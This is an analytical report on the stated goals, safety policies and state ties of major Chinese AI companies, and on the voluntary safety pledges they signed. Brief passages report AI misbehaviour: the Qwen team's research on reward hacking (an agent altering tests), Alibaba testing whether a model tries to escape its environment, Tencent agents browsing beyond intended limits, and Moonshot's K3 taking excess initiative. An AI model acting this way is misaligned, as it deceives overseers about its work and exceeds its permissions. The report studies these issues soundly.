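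Moonshot has had a different kind of public support. Two days after the K3 launch, the Beijing Municipal Government advertised the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). When American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. A government would probably do the same for any national champion. In the remarks quoted above, Yang explains his aims in terms of discovery and products, without appealing to the nation. There is too little evidence to rank Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek by how much the state influences them.

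Zhipu's founder has said the most about safety, and DeepSeek went from near silence to a written policy during 2026. Moonshot has mainly responded to particular faults. It voluntarily disclosed that K3 takes too much initiative, opened a review when Mindgard's findings became public, and filtered dangerous data out of the training of K3.1 Pro. These steps are useful, but Moonshot did not say in any of them what test result would make it withhold a model's weights. MiniMax has offered only a signature and a slogan, which is too little to compare it with the other three.

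## Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu all grew rich before they trained large language models, and their businesses don't depend on AGI. Their leaders can therefore present AI as a better way to shop, chat, watch videos or search, and they mostly do. The exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who said in September 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence.

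### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

Wu made this argument on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full speech in English. Wu defines AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities comparable to a person's, and says it now appears inevitable. He describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognition and can improve itself. He says AGI would free people from 80% of routine work, while superintelligence would create "super scientists" to work on disease, climate change and interstellar travel. Li (2025) went further than the transcript in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, calling superintelligence Alibaba's ultimate goal.

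Wu divides the route into three stages. In the first, AI learns from text people have put on the internet. In the second, where he thinks the world is now, it assists people by using software tools and writing code. In the third, it surpasses them, which he says will require raw data and the ability to teach itself.

Wu uses "raw data" to mean direct records of the physical world. He argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding because people created that knowledge and wrote it down, whereas in most other fields models have only human summaries to learn from. His example is a carmaker that plans next year's car from customer surveys. He believes an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a much better one. A self-teaching model would also improve its own architecture and adjust its parameters after every interaction. Liang Wenfeng admits that nobody has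 a working method for this kind of continual learning, while Wu describes it as what will happen next.

Wu cites AI's progress from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD in about three years as evidence that AGI is inevitable. But most of that progress came in fields where, by his own account, people had already supplied the data. It is weak evidence of what will happen in the fields his third stage depends on, where people have not supplied the data.

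Wu's use of the term AGI also changed between September and November. In September he called the second stage "autonomous action" and said it was already under way. That November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he listed the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. If the two lists match, then by his account AGI has begun. Yet in September he also said that today's agents mostly handle short, standardised tasks, which is far from general human ability.

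Near the end of the September speech, Wu asks how people will coexist with an intelligence greater than their own, and says Alibaba is optimistic. He says programmers can already give one instruction in the evening and find a finished system the next morning, and that one day everyone might have the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them around the clock. He expects that there may be more agents and robots than people, but he doesn't say who would control them or how anyone could stop one that went wrong. Liang's silence on the subject could partly reflect what his investors chose to ask, but Wu raised the question of coexistence himself in a prepared speech.

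In his speech, Wu says he wants Qwen to become "the 'Android' of the AI era", a free operating system on which anyone can build. He also predicts that the world will have only five or six cloud platforms large enough to run such models. People would then own their software but rent the machines it needs from a few companies, including Alibaba. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max the same day but offered it only through its own services, although Geopolitechs' introduction calls the model open-source. In 2026, Alibaba again did not release the weights of its flagship model.

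### What Alibaba publishes on safety

Alibaba's safety documents describe a much more ordinary technology than Wu's speech does. On the company's website, *AI Governance* ties Alibaba's models to its mission of helping merchants and other businesses grow, and *Our Approach* says that Alibaba built Qwen to be useful and "not just powerful in the lab".

Alibaba's *Model Governance* lists six principles: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. Alibaba prohibits using Qwen for fraud, trafficking, unauthorised surveillance, child sexual exploitation or the promotion of terrorism. The list of prohibited uses does not name biological weapons. Users must have a qualified professional review Qwen's output before relying on it for high-risk medical, legal or financial decisions. Alibaba enforces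 these rules with warnings, account limits and suspensions, which have no effect on someone running a downloaded copy.

To make its models safer, Alibaba Cloud says it also trains them on questions and answers about violations, bias, ethics and harmful behaviour. According to Longport's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*, the company fully assesses a model before it goes live, then adds protective barriers around it and inspects the results daily. Using these barriers alongside safety training seems sensible for a company that runs many of its models on its own servers, although Tang Jie rejects such barriers as patches.

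An assessment before launch works only if the model stays the same afterwards. Wu's third-stage model would change its parameters every time somebody used it, so within weeks the test results would no longer apply. To keep its promise of controllability, Alibaba would have to test the model continuously or limit what it could learn.

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team wrote about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. For instance, a coding agent might alter the test that checks its work instead of fixing the program. Colville quotes the team's conclusion that such behaviour is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Wu proposes sustained optimisation on a vast scale, with feedback from millions of users as the objective. If the Qwen team is right, his self-improving model would learn to exploit flaws in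 that feedback as well as to serve people better. That September, Alibaba also tested whether its newest model, Qwen3.8, would try to leave its test environment. The company's research therefore comes closer to addressing loss of control than either Wu's speech or its published principles do.

### Tencent's thresholds

Tencent describes AI as a way to improve what it already does. The Tencent Responsible AI Principles begin by stating that AI should always serve humanity, in line with the company's mission of "Tech for Good". At the annual shareholders' meeting in May 2023, Pony Ma compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said that getting the light bulb out a month earlier would not matter much in the long run.

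Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI and made chief AI scientist in December 2025, has kept to the same theme. Zheng and Liao report in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* that he answered complaints about Tencent's slow start by saying that the second half of the race was only beginning. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay in which he argued that the methods for training AI now work on almost any well-defined problem, so the harder job is to choose problems worth solving and measure whether the solutions help anyone. This suits Tencent, which knows a lot about what its users do. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he wants the company's models to put a user's context, such as chat history, ahead of benchmark scores.

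Neither the principles nor the August 2026 announcement of the Hy4 preview model names AGI as a goal. But Tencent said in that announcement that the model had taken part in its own development through an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The model suggested changes to training methods and data, ran experiments, and used the results to plan the next ones. It also increased the throughput of its own serving system by 31.8%. That makes the model cheaper to run but not more capable, so the evidence for self-improvement is still modest. When Tencent released the finished Hy4 in November, it said it was moving to the next stage of the process. Tencent is working on the mechanism that Wu and Tang expect to lead to superintelligence, but presents it as a way to improve research and development.

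Tencent's safety principles are general. Tencent (2026) reported in April that it had formalised its commitment to them during 2025. The principles commit the company to managing privacy, data security, fairness and misuse, and to setting "safety red lines" across development and use. They do not specify the red lines or what Tencent would do if a model crossed one.

Tencent limited Hy4's training on cyberattacks and had its own specialists test the model. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that the company found no meaningful ability to make harmful biological experiments easier. An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a Vietnamese account, adds that Hy4 was well below the high-risk threshold for biology that Tencent had set for itself. This gave outsiders a first idea of one of Tencent's risk thresholds,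 which are a basic part of any frontier safety framework. Outsiders cannot judge how far below the threshold Hy4 is without knowing the threshold and the tests. Tencent promised to publish a system card, a report describing the model's safety testing, along with the weights.

Yao gave his warning about a threshold of real harm a few days after the launch, at a scientific symposium in Hong Kong. He was speaking of models in general, and he put cyberattacks first and biology "soon" after, so this does not contradict Tencent's claims for Hy4. According to An ninh Thủ đô, he also said that Chinese companies, and any company that works with open models, must take these dangers seriously. He thought biology would be harder to manage than hacking because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. Yao, who is in charge of Tencent's models, was directly acknowledging responsibility. His warning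 also implies that a future Tencent model may cross the threshold, but he did not say what would happen to that model's weights. Inc. Russia reports only that he considered a mixture of open and closed models best.

At the same event, Yao announced plans for laboratories in which AI would run complex experiments from start to finish. These laboratories could speed up drug discovery, but they would also require models to become very good at the practical biology he had just warned about.

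His warning concerns people who misuse a model, but Tencent has had a minor problem with models themselves doing something nobody asked for. In October 2026 it disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, after researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its review had found no deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls on agents' internet access, according to Sunil and Baptista.

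### ByteDance and the upper limit of intelligence

ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok, and its corporate mission is to inspire creativity and enrich life. In 2025 Seed, the research unit ByteDance set up in 2023 to build large models, described its aim on its website as finding new approaches to general intelligence and pursuing the upper limits of what AI can do. In January 2025 Seed started a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research, and gave the researchers more time before judging their results.

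The ambition seems to come from ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. According to Chinese press accounts of staff meetings, which are weaker evidence than a website, he complained in January 2024 that the company had only begun discussing GPT seriously in 2023. By early 2025 he had made pursuing the upper limit of intelligence a company-wide goal. It is even harder to tell when that limit has been reached than when AGI has, so the goal has the same drawback as Yang Zhilin's AGI without a finish line.

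ByteDance kept its flagship Doubao models closed in 2025 and sold access to them through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. It released some smaller models, including the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS in August 2025. Commercial reasons are probably enough to explain why it kept the flagship models closed. DeepSeek became famous by giving its models away, but ByteDance already had one of China's most popular chatbots and several enormous apps to promote it. Publishing the weights would have brought it few new users and helped its rivals. Keeping them closed also lets ByteDance control how people use its strongest models.

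By the end of 2025, ByteDance had not published a frontier safety framework. Its public rules were mostly those of a media company, covering harmful content, children, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated video. Of the four companies, it had the widest gap between its research unit's ambition and what it said about the dangers of AI.

### Baidu's case for applications

Robin Li of Baidu has been the most sceptical of the four leaders. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that AGI, which he defined as AI as smart as a human, was more than ten years away. He thought the most powerful models then were far from that level and worried that progress was too slow. Two months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he told developers that a model without applications, open or closed, was worthless, and urged them to compete on applications instead of models.

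This was also good advice for Baidu's business. Baidu could add AI to its search, maps, driverless taxis and cloud service, while competition was driving down the price of models. But Li's doubts about AGI were inconvenient for a company trying to attract researchers, which is some reason to think he meant them. He expressed them before the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026, so his view may have changed.

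His opinion of open models changed much faster. In the spring of 2024 he argued that they would fall further and further behind. He said volunteers can improve open software such as Linux by sending in corrections, but can't do the same for a language model because training takes so much computing power. He thought only closed models would earn enough to pay for that.

Less than a month after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced on 14 February 2025 that it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5, and it published the weights of ten versions on 30 June. On an earnings call in February, Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps people adopt them. His reasons were commercial both before and after the reversal. Liang defended openness as part of a research culture, but Li treated it as a way to distribute models, so Baidu could drop it as quickly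 as it had adopted it.

Baidu's best-known safety statement is much older than its language models. In 2018 Li proposed four ethical principles for AI and put safety and controllability (*anquan kekong*, 安全可控) first. Another was that AI should help people learn and grow instead of surpassing and replacing them. Taken literally, this principle rules out Wu's third stage, which is defined by AI surpassing humans. But Li did not make it a limit on what Baidu may build. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also signed an industry safety pledge in December 2024, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* records.

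### Who needs a grand goal

An enormous goal helps a new research company raise money and hire people, because the company has little to offer except what it might achieve. An established company has to satisfy customers who want something that works now and shareholders who compare this year's profit with last year's. A better model for choosing advertisements earns back its cost immediately, but nobody knows how superintelligence would affect advertising.

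Large Chinese technology companies also had a political reason for modesty. In 2020 the authorities halted the listing of Ant, the finance company linked to Alibaba, after Jack Ma criticised regulators in a speech. In 2021 they began a campaign against the "disorderly expansion of capital". Afra, a writer whose column on Wu's speech appeared in ChinaTalk, says big companies then stopped talking about grand visions and instead stressed compliance and stability.

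Alibaba fits this explanation poorly. It is large and listed, and it suffered most conspicuously from Ma's speech, yet Afra considers Wu the first head of a major Chinese technology company to promote superintelligence seriously. The difference is that Alibaba rents out computing power, which superintelligence would need in vast amounts, so a forecast of superintelligence is also a forecast of demand for Alibaba's cloud. In an introduction to the column, ChinaTalk's editor found Wu's delivery sincere but thought that cloud growth and the rise in the share price explained more.

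Wu's spending plans support the editor's view. He promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, with more to follow, and expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. In the same speech he said that the number of tokens people use was doubling every two to three months, a rate that would multiply it at least sixteenfold in a year. More efficient chips and models would close some of the gap between these growth rates. Still, 26% a year is a reasonable plan for a cloud company that expects strong demand, even if superintelligence never arrives. Wu may believe everything he said, but his plans don't prove it because they require no sacrifice from Alibaba.

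Cloud sales cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three companies sell cloud services too. At Davos in January 2026, Tencent Cloud talked about retailers designing products and researchers looking for medicines. Tencent gets most of its income from games, advertising and payments, so it has less to gain from exciting investors about computing power. ByteDance is a consumer company, but its research unit, Seed, talks like a start-up because it has to hire people who could work for DeepSeek and who want to hear about AGI.

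So the audience a company needs predicts its stated goal better than its size does. Wu was addressing cloud customers and shareholders, Seed was recruiting researchers, and Robin Li wanted developers to build on Baidu's models. This also explains why Alibaba promises superintelligence at a conference and practical help for merchants on its website.

### Legal duties and catastrophic risks

Chinese rules would require most of the safety work these companies describe even if none of them had ever considered catastrophic risks. Since August 2023, any company in China that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 standard, translated by CSET, lists more than 30 risks. Some are familiar everywhere, such as bias, copyright and leaks of personal data, while others concern how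 a model answers questions about Chinese history and the political system. Mint points out that the state requires many Chinese safeguards, so they do not depend on what companies volunteer.

The standard requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. These pass marks are workable for rude or politically unwelcome answers, because one bad reply does limited damage, but they would be useless for biological weapons. A model that gave working instructions to one person in twenty could pass, and a determined person could get them by asking repeatedly.

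Much of Alibaba's published safety work concerns legal compliance. The assessment Longport describes measures how much generated content passes in each risk category, and Qwen Cloud screens every request and reply for illegal or harmful material. Some of the rules reflect foreign law, such as the ban on using Qwen to infer people's emotions at work or school, which closely follows the wording of the European Union's AI Act. A policy on catastrophic risk would instead start with the worst the model could do, either in the hands of a skilled attacker or acting by itself.

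Tencent's biological threshold and the Qwen team's research on reward hacking belong to the other kind. Inc. Russia also reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei presented a paper at Wuzhen warning that models able to design pathogens pose high risks to public health. All of this dates from 2026, except possibly the paper, since the site says only that the companies had presented it earlier.

Tencent's limits on Hy4's hacking ability are harder to classify. They reduce a serious danger, but Tencent announced them a month after the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. If Beijing adopts the ban, such limits will become partly a legal duty. The draft that Ding and Anderson describe does not mention biology, so Tencent would still decide for itself how much biological skill is too much.

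## How state priorities shape what the companies say

The Chinese government set out its goals for AI in 2017, two years before Tang Jie's group founded Zhipu and six years before DeepSeek existed. Officials have revised those goals several times since, and company leaders often use similar words. The similarity doesn't show who influenced whom, so it matters who used the words first and what the speaker stood to gain or lose.

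### What Beijing says AI is for

The basic policy document is the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which China's cabinet set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The cabinet wanted AI in factories, hospitals, courts and the armed forces, and it told planners to "remain oriented toward application". One of the plan's four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open", though the paragraph under that heading also covers sharing technology between civilian and military researchers. The cabinet admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

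Xi Jinping summarized the doctrine for the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials, on 25 April 2025. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he told them to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He also wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software.

Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, turned this into targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus". The plan covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and foreign cooperation. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to pass a "penetration rate" of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no goal for AGI. It does not define the rate, which could refer to people, companies or devices.

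The five-year plan that the legislature approved in March 2026 mentions AGI only briefly. In Euclera's translation, officials will encourage work on agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, complained that this was less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts that building ever larger models is the only route. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general artificial intelligence" without the connotations of the English "AGI".

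*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The plan is much bolder on chips. It promises "unconventional measures" to win "decisive breakthroughs" in several technologies, including integrated circuits, but doesn't specify the measures. Trivium China found a clue in the Central Party School's newspaper, which cited American and European chip laws, with their huge subsidies and local production rules, as examples of unconventional means.

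Xi brought these themes together in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (full English text in Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and did not mention AGI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. The 2017 plan set 1 trillion yuan as its 2030 target for the core AI industry, so China has reached the target early if both figures count the same industries.

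Xi also said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says this was his first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically. She is less sure what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same forum that Chinese officials saw model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as the models approached the frontier.

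In this doctrine, openness is compatible with national advantage. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Xi presented the same policy as help for countries that might otherwise miss out. The policy can both help countries and make them dependent, since a ministry in a poor country may get a good free model and still find it expensive to switch later.

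### The levers

Officials can influence what founders say without dictating it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, described speakers giving policy guidance "that companies will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". Both the benefits of aligning and the consequences of misreading the guidance are fairly concrete.

Registration gives officials a say over every major launch, so a company that releases a new service every few months repeatedly needs the same regulators' goodwill. The new five-year plan calls for strengthening both the security assessment and the algorithm filing that public chatbots already need. The content rules apply to what the model tells users and don't stop a founder from pursuing AGI, but a founder whose chatbot must avoid a political subject has an obvious reason to avoid it too.

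State investment gives officials limited direct power over the companies. The national AI fund supplied only 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round, and Liang Wenfeng can outvote all his investors. Zhipu has had state-backed investors for longer than DeepSeek. Officials may have more influence through their power to approve share listings. The five-year plan promises to help good technology companies list, and both DeepSeek and Zhipu want to list in Shanghai, where the authorities can delay or refuse. Chinese founders know that the authorities halted Ant's listing in 2020.

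Public procurement affects the companies unequally. Xi named procurement as a policy tool in April 2025, and the five-year plan promises that the government will buy more domestic innovations. Many government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their systems after R1 came out, but ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek earns nothing when an organisation runs the free weights on its own machines. Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing models on customers' systems, which is what a ministry or state-owned bank is likely to want, so it has more to lose than DeepSeek by annoying officials.

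Chips may give the state its strongest influence over the labs, because the labs cannot get enough of them. ChinaTalk, working from the unconfirmed transcript of Liang's investor meeting, reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Liang had said that matching the biggest foreign models would take 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips, so DeepSeek got about 8% of that number. It is unclear whether officials had any part in setting the allocation, but they have pressed the labs to use Chinese hardware. According to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, officials had not yet put similar pressure on the labs over distillation.

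Local governments can also influence who gets computing power. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes the city of Beijing's 2023 plans to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. Teams building large models in the city would probably have got priority.

Invitations to official meetings give founders status. Liang joined a symposium with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so officials had chosen him before the model disrupted American markets. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story, describes state television pictures of him among grey-haired academics, officials and leaders of state-owned companies. The pictures showed banks, customers and local officials across China that he had the government's approval.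 But the premier had invited him to comment on policy, and the five-year plan promises companies a larger role in national decisions on technology, so founders can also influence the state.

### Set phrases and their dates

A company that used an idea before it appeared in an official text did not take the idea from that text. If the official text came first, the company may have taken the idea from it, or both may have drawn on a third source.

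| Subject | Company statement | Official statement | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | High-Flyer will "explore the essence of AGI" (April 2023) | Politburo: attach importance to general AI (28 April 2023) | Company first |
| Living with AI | Eddie Wu asks how people will coexist with a greater intelligence (September 2025) | Xi: "How to get along with thinking machines?" (July 2026) | Company first |
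| Original research | Liang: China should stop freeriding (July 2024) | 2017 plan: China lacks original results | Partial echo |
| Chips | Liang: replacing Nvidia is a "historic mission" (May 2026) | Five-year plan: "decisive breakthroughs" (March 2026) | Echo |
| National purpose | Tang: AI must serve human welfare and national strategy (July 2026) | 2017 plan: AI belongs at "the national strategic level" | Echo |
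| Applications | Liang: sales are a by-product of AGI work (May 2026) | Xi: "strongly oriented toward applications" (April 2025) | Departure |
| Goal | Wu: AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence (September 2025) | AI Plus: adoption targets (August 2025) | Departure |

High-Flyer was only about two weeks ahead of the Politburo on AGI. Baptista's *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek* quotes the fund's announcement. *DeepSeek LLM*, a weak source because it copies an encyclopaedia article, dates the new laboratory to 14 April 2023. Che's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* dates the Politburo's statement to two weeks later. Neither is likely to have prompted the other. ChatGPT's release the previous November probably prompted both. High-Flyer also promised AI that "benefits all of humanity", which resembles Xi's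 language but is closer to OpenAI's mission statement.

The companies' actions show more clearly that they were ahead of the state in pursuing general AI. Zhipu set out in 2019 to make machines think like people, and High-Flyer was buying chips in bulk by 2021. According to Heide, the state's 2017 plan and the documents that followed rarely mentioned general systems. He quotes a state newspaper's 2023 definition that requires only "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is far easier to meet than Tang's relativity test.

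China's cabinet complained in 2017 that the country lacked original research. Liang's call for such research in 2024 sounded daring, but it addressed the same problem, which he may have noticed on his own. He also emphasized contributing to research that everyone shares, while Xi emphasized depending less on others.

Officials endorsed open source before the companies made it important. The 2017 plan recommended "open-source sharing" in general terms. The AI Plus document, released seven months after DeepSeek's R1, proposed incentives for open-source contributions and university course credit for students who make them. In March 2026, Li Qiang told the legislature that Chinese models led the world's open-source ecosystem. The timing suggests that officials supported open models more strongly after DeepSeek showed that such models could raise China's standing.

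Tang's language is the clearest case of a company echoing state priorities. In July 2026 he called a national purpose a founding rule, but the founding vision in his January letter didn't mention it. The new five-year plan came out between the two. His claim that real *anquan* comes from building, sharing and supervising in the open also resembles an official slogan, "joint building with shared benefits", which Colville traces to 2006. His main safety programme is in interpretability, which the plan lists among its priorities for AI research. Tang has good technical reasons to study how models work, but the plan also gives him a reason to expect official support.

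It is harder to tell whether Liang's phrase "historic mission" reflects state priorities or his own views. He was speaking privately to investors and might have had no reason to please officials, but the state fund joined the round that closed the next month, and its staff may have been in the room. He also told investors that DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support China's hardware industry, and that it could get some "noncompliant" chips elsewhere. He probably would not have mentioned the noncompliant chips if he were only repeating policy.

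Alibaba uses different language for different audiences. The terms "people-centricity" and "controllability" on its undated governance page are close to standard official language. Wu's superintelligence speech came less than a month after the release of AI Plus and went well beyond anything in it. Wu also asked publicly how people would live alongside a superior intelligence, ten months before Xi asked a similar question. Xi answered that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", whereas Wu expects it to surpass people.

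The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu differ most from state doctrine on applications. Xi wants AI in every industry and said in Shanghai that AI was moving "from the digital world into the physical world". Liang leaves robots until last and, according to ChinaTalk, considered closing DeepSeek's consumer products. Tang has said Zhipu will not chase quick profits from applications for two years.

The companies also depart from state priorities on jobs. The government fears unrest and wants to keep people in work. AI Plus asks officials to favour uses of AI that create employment. Colville reports that on 24 October 2026 the State Council went further, asking for a "steady and cautious" approach in labour-intensive industries and for job-risk assessments before officials approve disruptive projects. Tang, however, expects fully automated companies, Wu says AGI would take over 80% of routine work,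 and Liang's test of continual learning is whether a model can replace an employee.

DeepSeek has departed from the official tone even at an official event. China's internet regulator co-hosts the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and the theme in November 2026 was open source. The head of a Chinese developers' community praised open source there as an expression of traditional Chinese magnanimity. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said on a panel that open source could amplify AI's safety problems and that his lab was exploring limits on some capabilities. The researcher added that closed models carry risks too.

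### Instruments of the state, or borrowers of its language

Those who see the companies as instruments of the state can point to how much the companies depend on it. Officials decide whether a company may launch a chatbot or list in Shanghai, and they can influence who gets scarce computing power. Company leaders complain about American chip controls but rarely criticise Beijing. Even an independent founder can serve the state's interests, because China gains influence whenever a foreign developer adopts an open Chinese model, whatever the company's reason for releasing it.

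Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, and DigiChina called the release "seemingly coordinated". If so, a private company timed its most important launch to suit the president. But the World AI Conference also gives Chinese labs their largest audience of the year, so Moonshot might have chosen the date anyway.

Supporters of this view can also explain the departures. In the five-year plan, the government promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes. In their view, the government cares about chips, adoption and political obedience, and lets researchers pursue AGI because stronger models serve all three. If so, a founder who talks about superintelligence is using a freedom that the state has given and could take back.

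The opposing case is that the founders' goals are older than the pressures on them and have cost them money, whereas using official phrases requires no such sacrifice. "National strategy" is so broad that it commits Tang to no particular product or experiment. It also protects him, and the plan's half-sentence on general AI lets any lab describe its own ambition as a national priority. ChinaTalk similarly portrays Liang as someone who does not want to be an open part of "China, Inc." but sees value in aligning with Beijing on technological independence.

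The second account fits the companies' research goals better. If Beijing had chosen those goals, DeepSeek would probably be building applications and robots, and Wu would have talked about adoption rates. The first account is more convincing about the limits the founders work within, including which chips they say they prefer and which political subjects they avoid. Tang's shift in 2026 partly fits both accounts, because his research programme stayed much the same while his description of the company's purpose moved closer to the state's priorities.

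The evidence is weakest on openness because there has been little conflict over it. The Wire China (2026) observed that open weights have so far suited both the industry and Beijing. The export limits that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 could end that. If they take effect and a founder objects publicly, risking his next stock listing or chip order, it will be hard to keep calling him an instrument of the state. Silence would be weaker evidence, because he could still be arguing with officials in private.

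## Safety commitments and dialogues the companies have joined

Seven of the eight companies have signed at least one voluntary safety pledge. Both main pledges had government backing. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The two pledges overlap a good deal, but only the Seoul signatories promise to stop work on a model they cannot make safe.

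Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul pledge, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory. Singer says in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the others were not simply overlooked. The British government added more names on 7 February 2025, three days before a follow-up summit in Paris. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax was among them. Another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, and two American companies also joined, bringing the total to 20.

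Seventeen companies signed the alliance pledge. AGORA lists them under literal translations of their registered names, which makes some of them hard to recognize. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Volcano Engine" is ByteDance's cloud business. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu also signed. Moonshot is on neither list, though it could be one of five companies that joined a revised version of the alliance pledge in 2025.

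### What the signatories promised

The clause numbers in this table come from the AGORA archive's copies of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and the alliance pledge.

| Subject | Seoul pledge | Alliance pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Red-team models before each release or update, with priority to reasoning and to fields such as healthcare, finance and law (II) |
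| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice and give examples (II) | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
| Safeguards | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds (III) | Outline how the company identifies and reduces risks (I) |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (IV) | Nothing |
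| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources (VI) | Name a responsible leader and set up a specialist team (I) |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and report on carrying it out (preamble, VII) | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks, with no deadline (V) |
| Outside checks | Explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII) | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure (preamble) |
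| Open models | Nothing specific | Take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source work (I) |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights from theft and insiders (preamble) | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, probe systems for weaknesses and plan for incidents (III, IV) |
| Research | Give priority to societal risks (preamble) | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots (VI) |

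Under the Seoul pledge, a company that finds a risk above its threshold must add safeguards and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". When it announced the pledge, the UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this.

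The stopping clause is especially demanding for companies that publish their weights, because they could count only safeguards that users cannot remove from a downloaded model.

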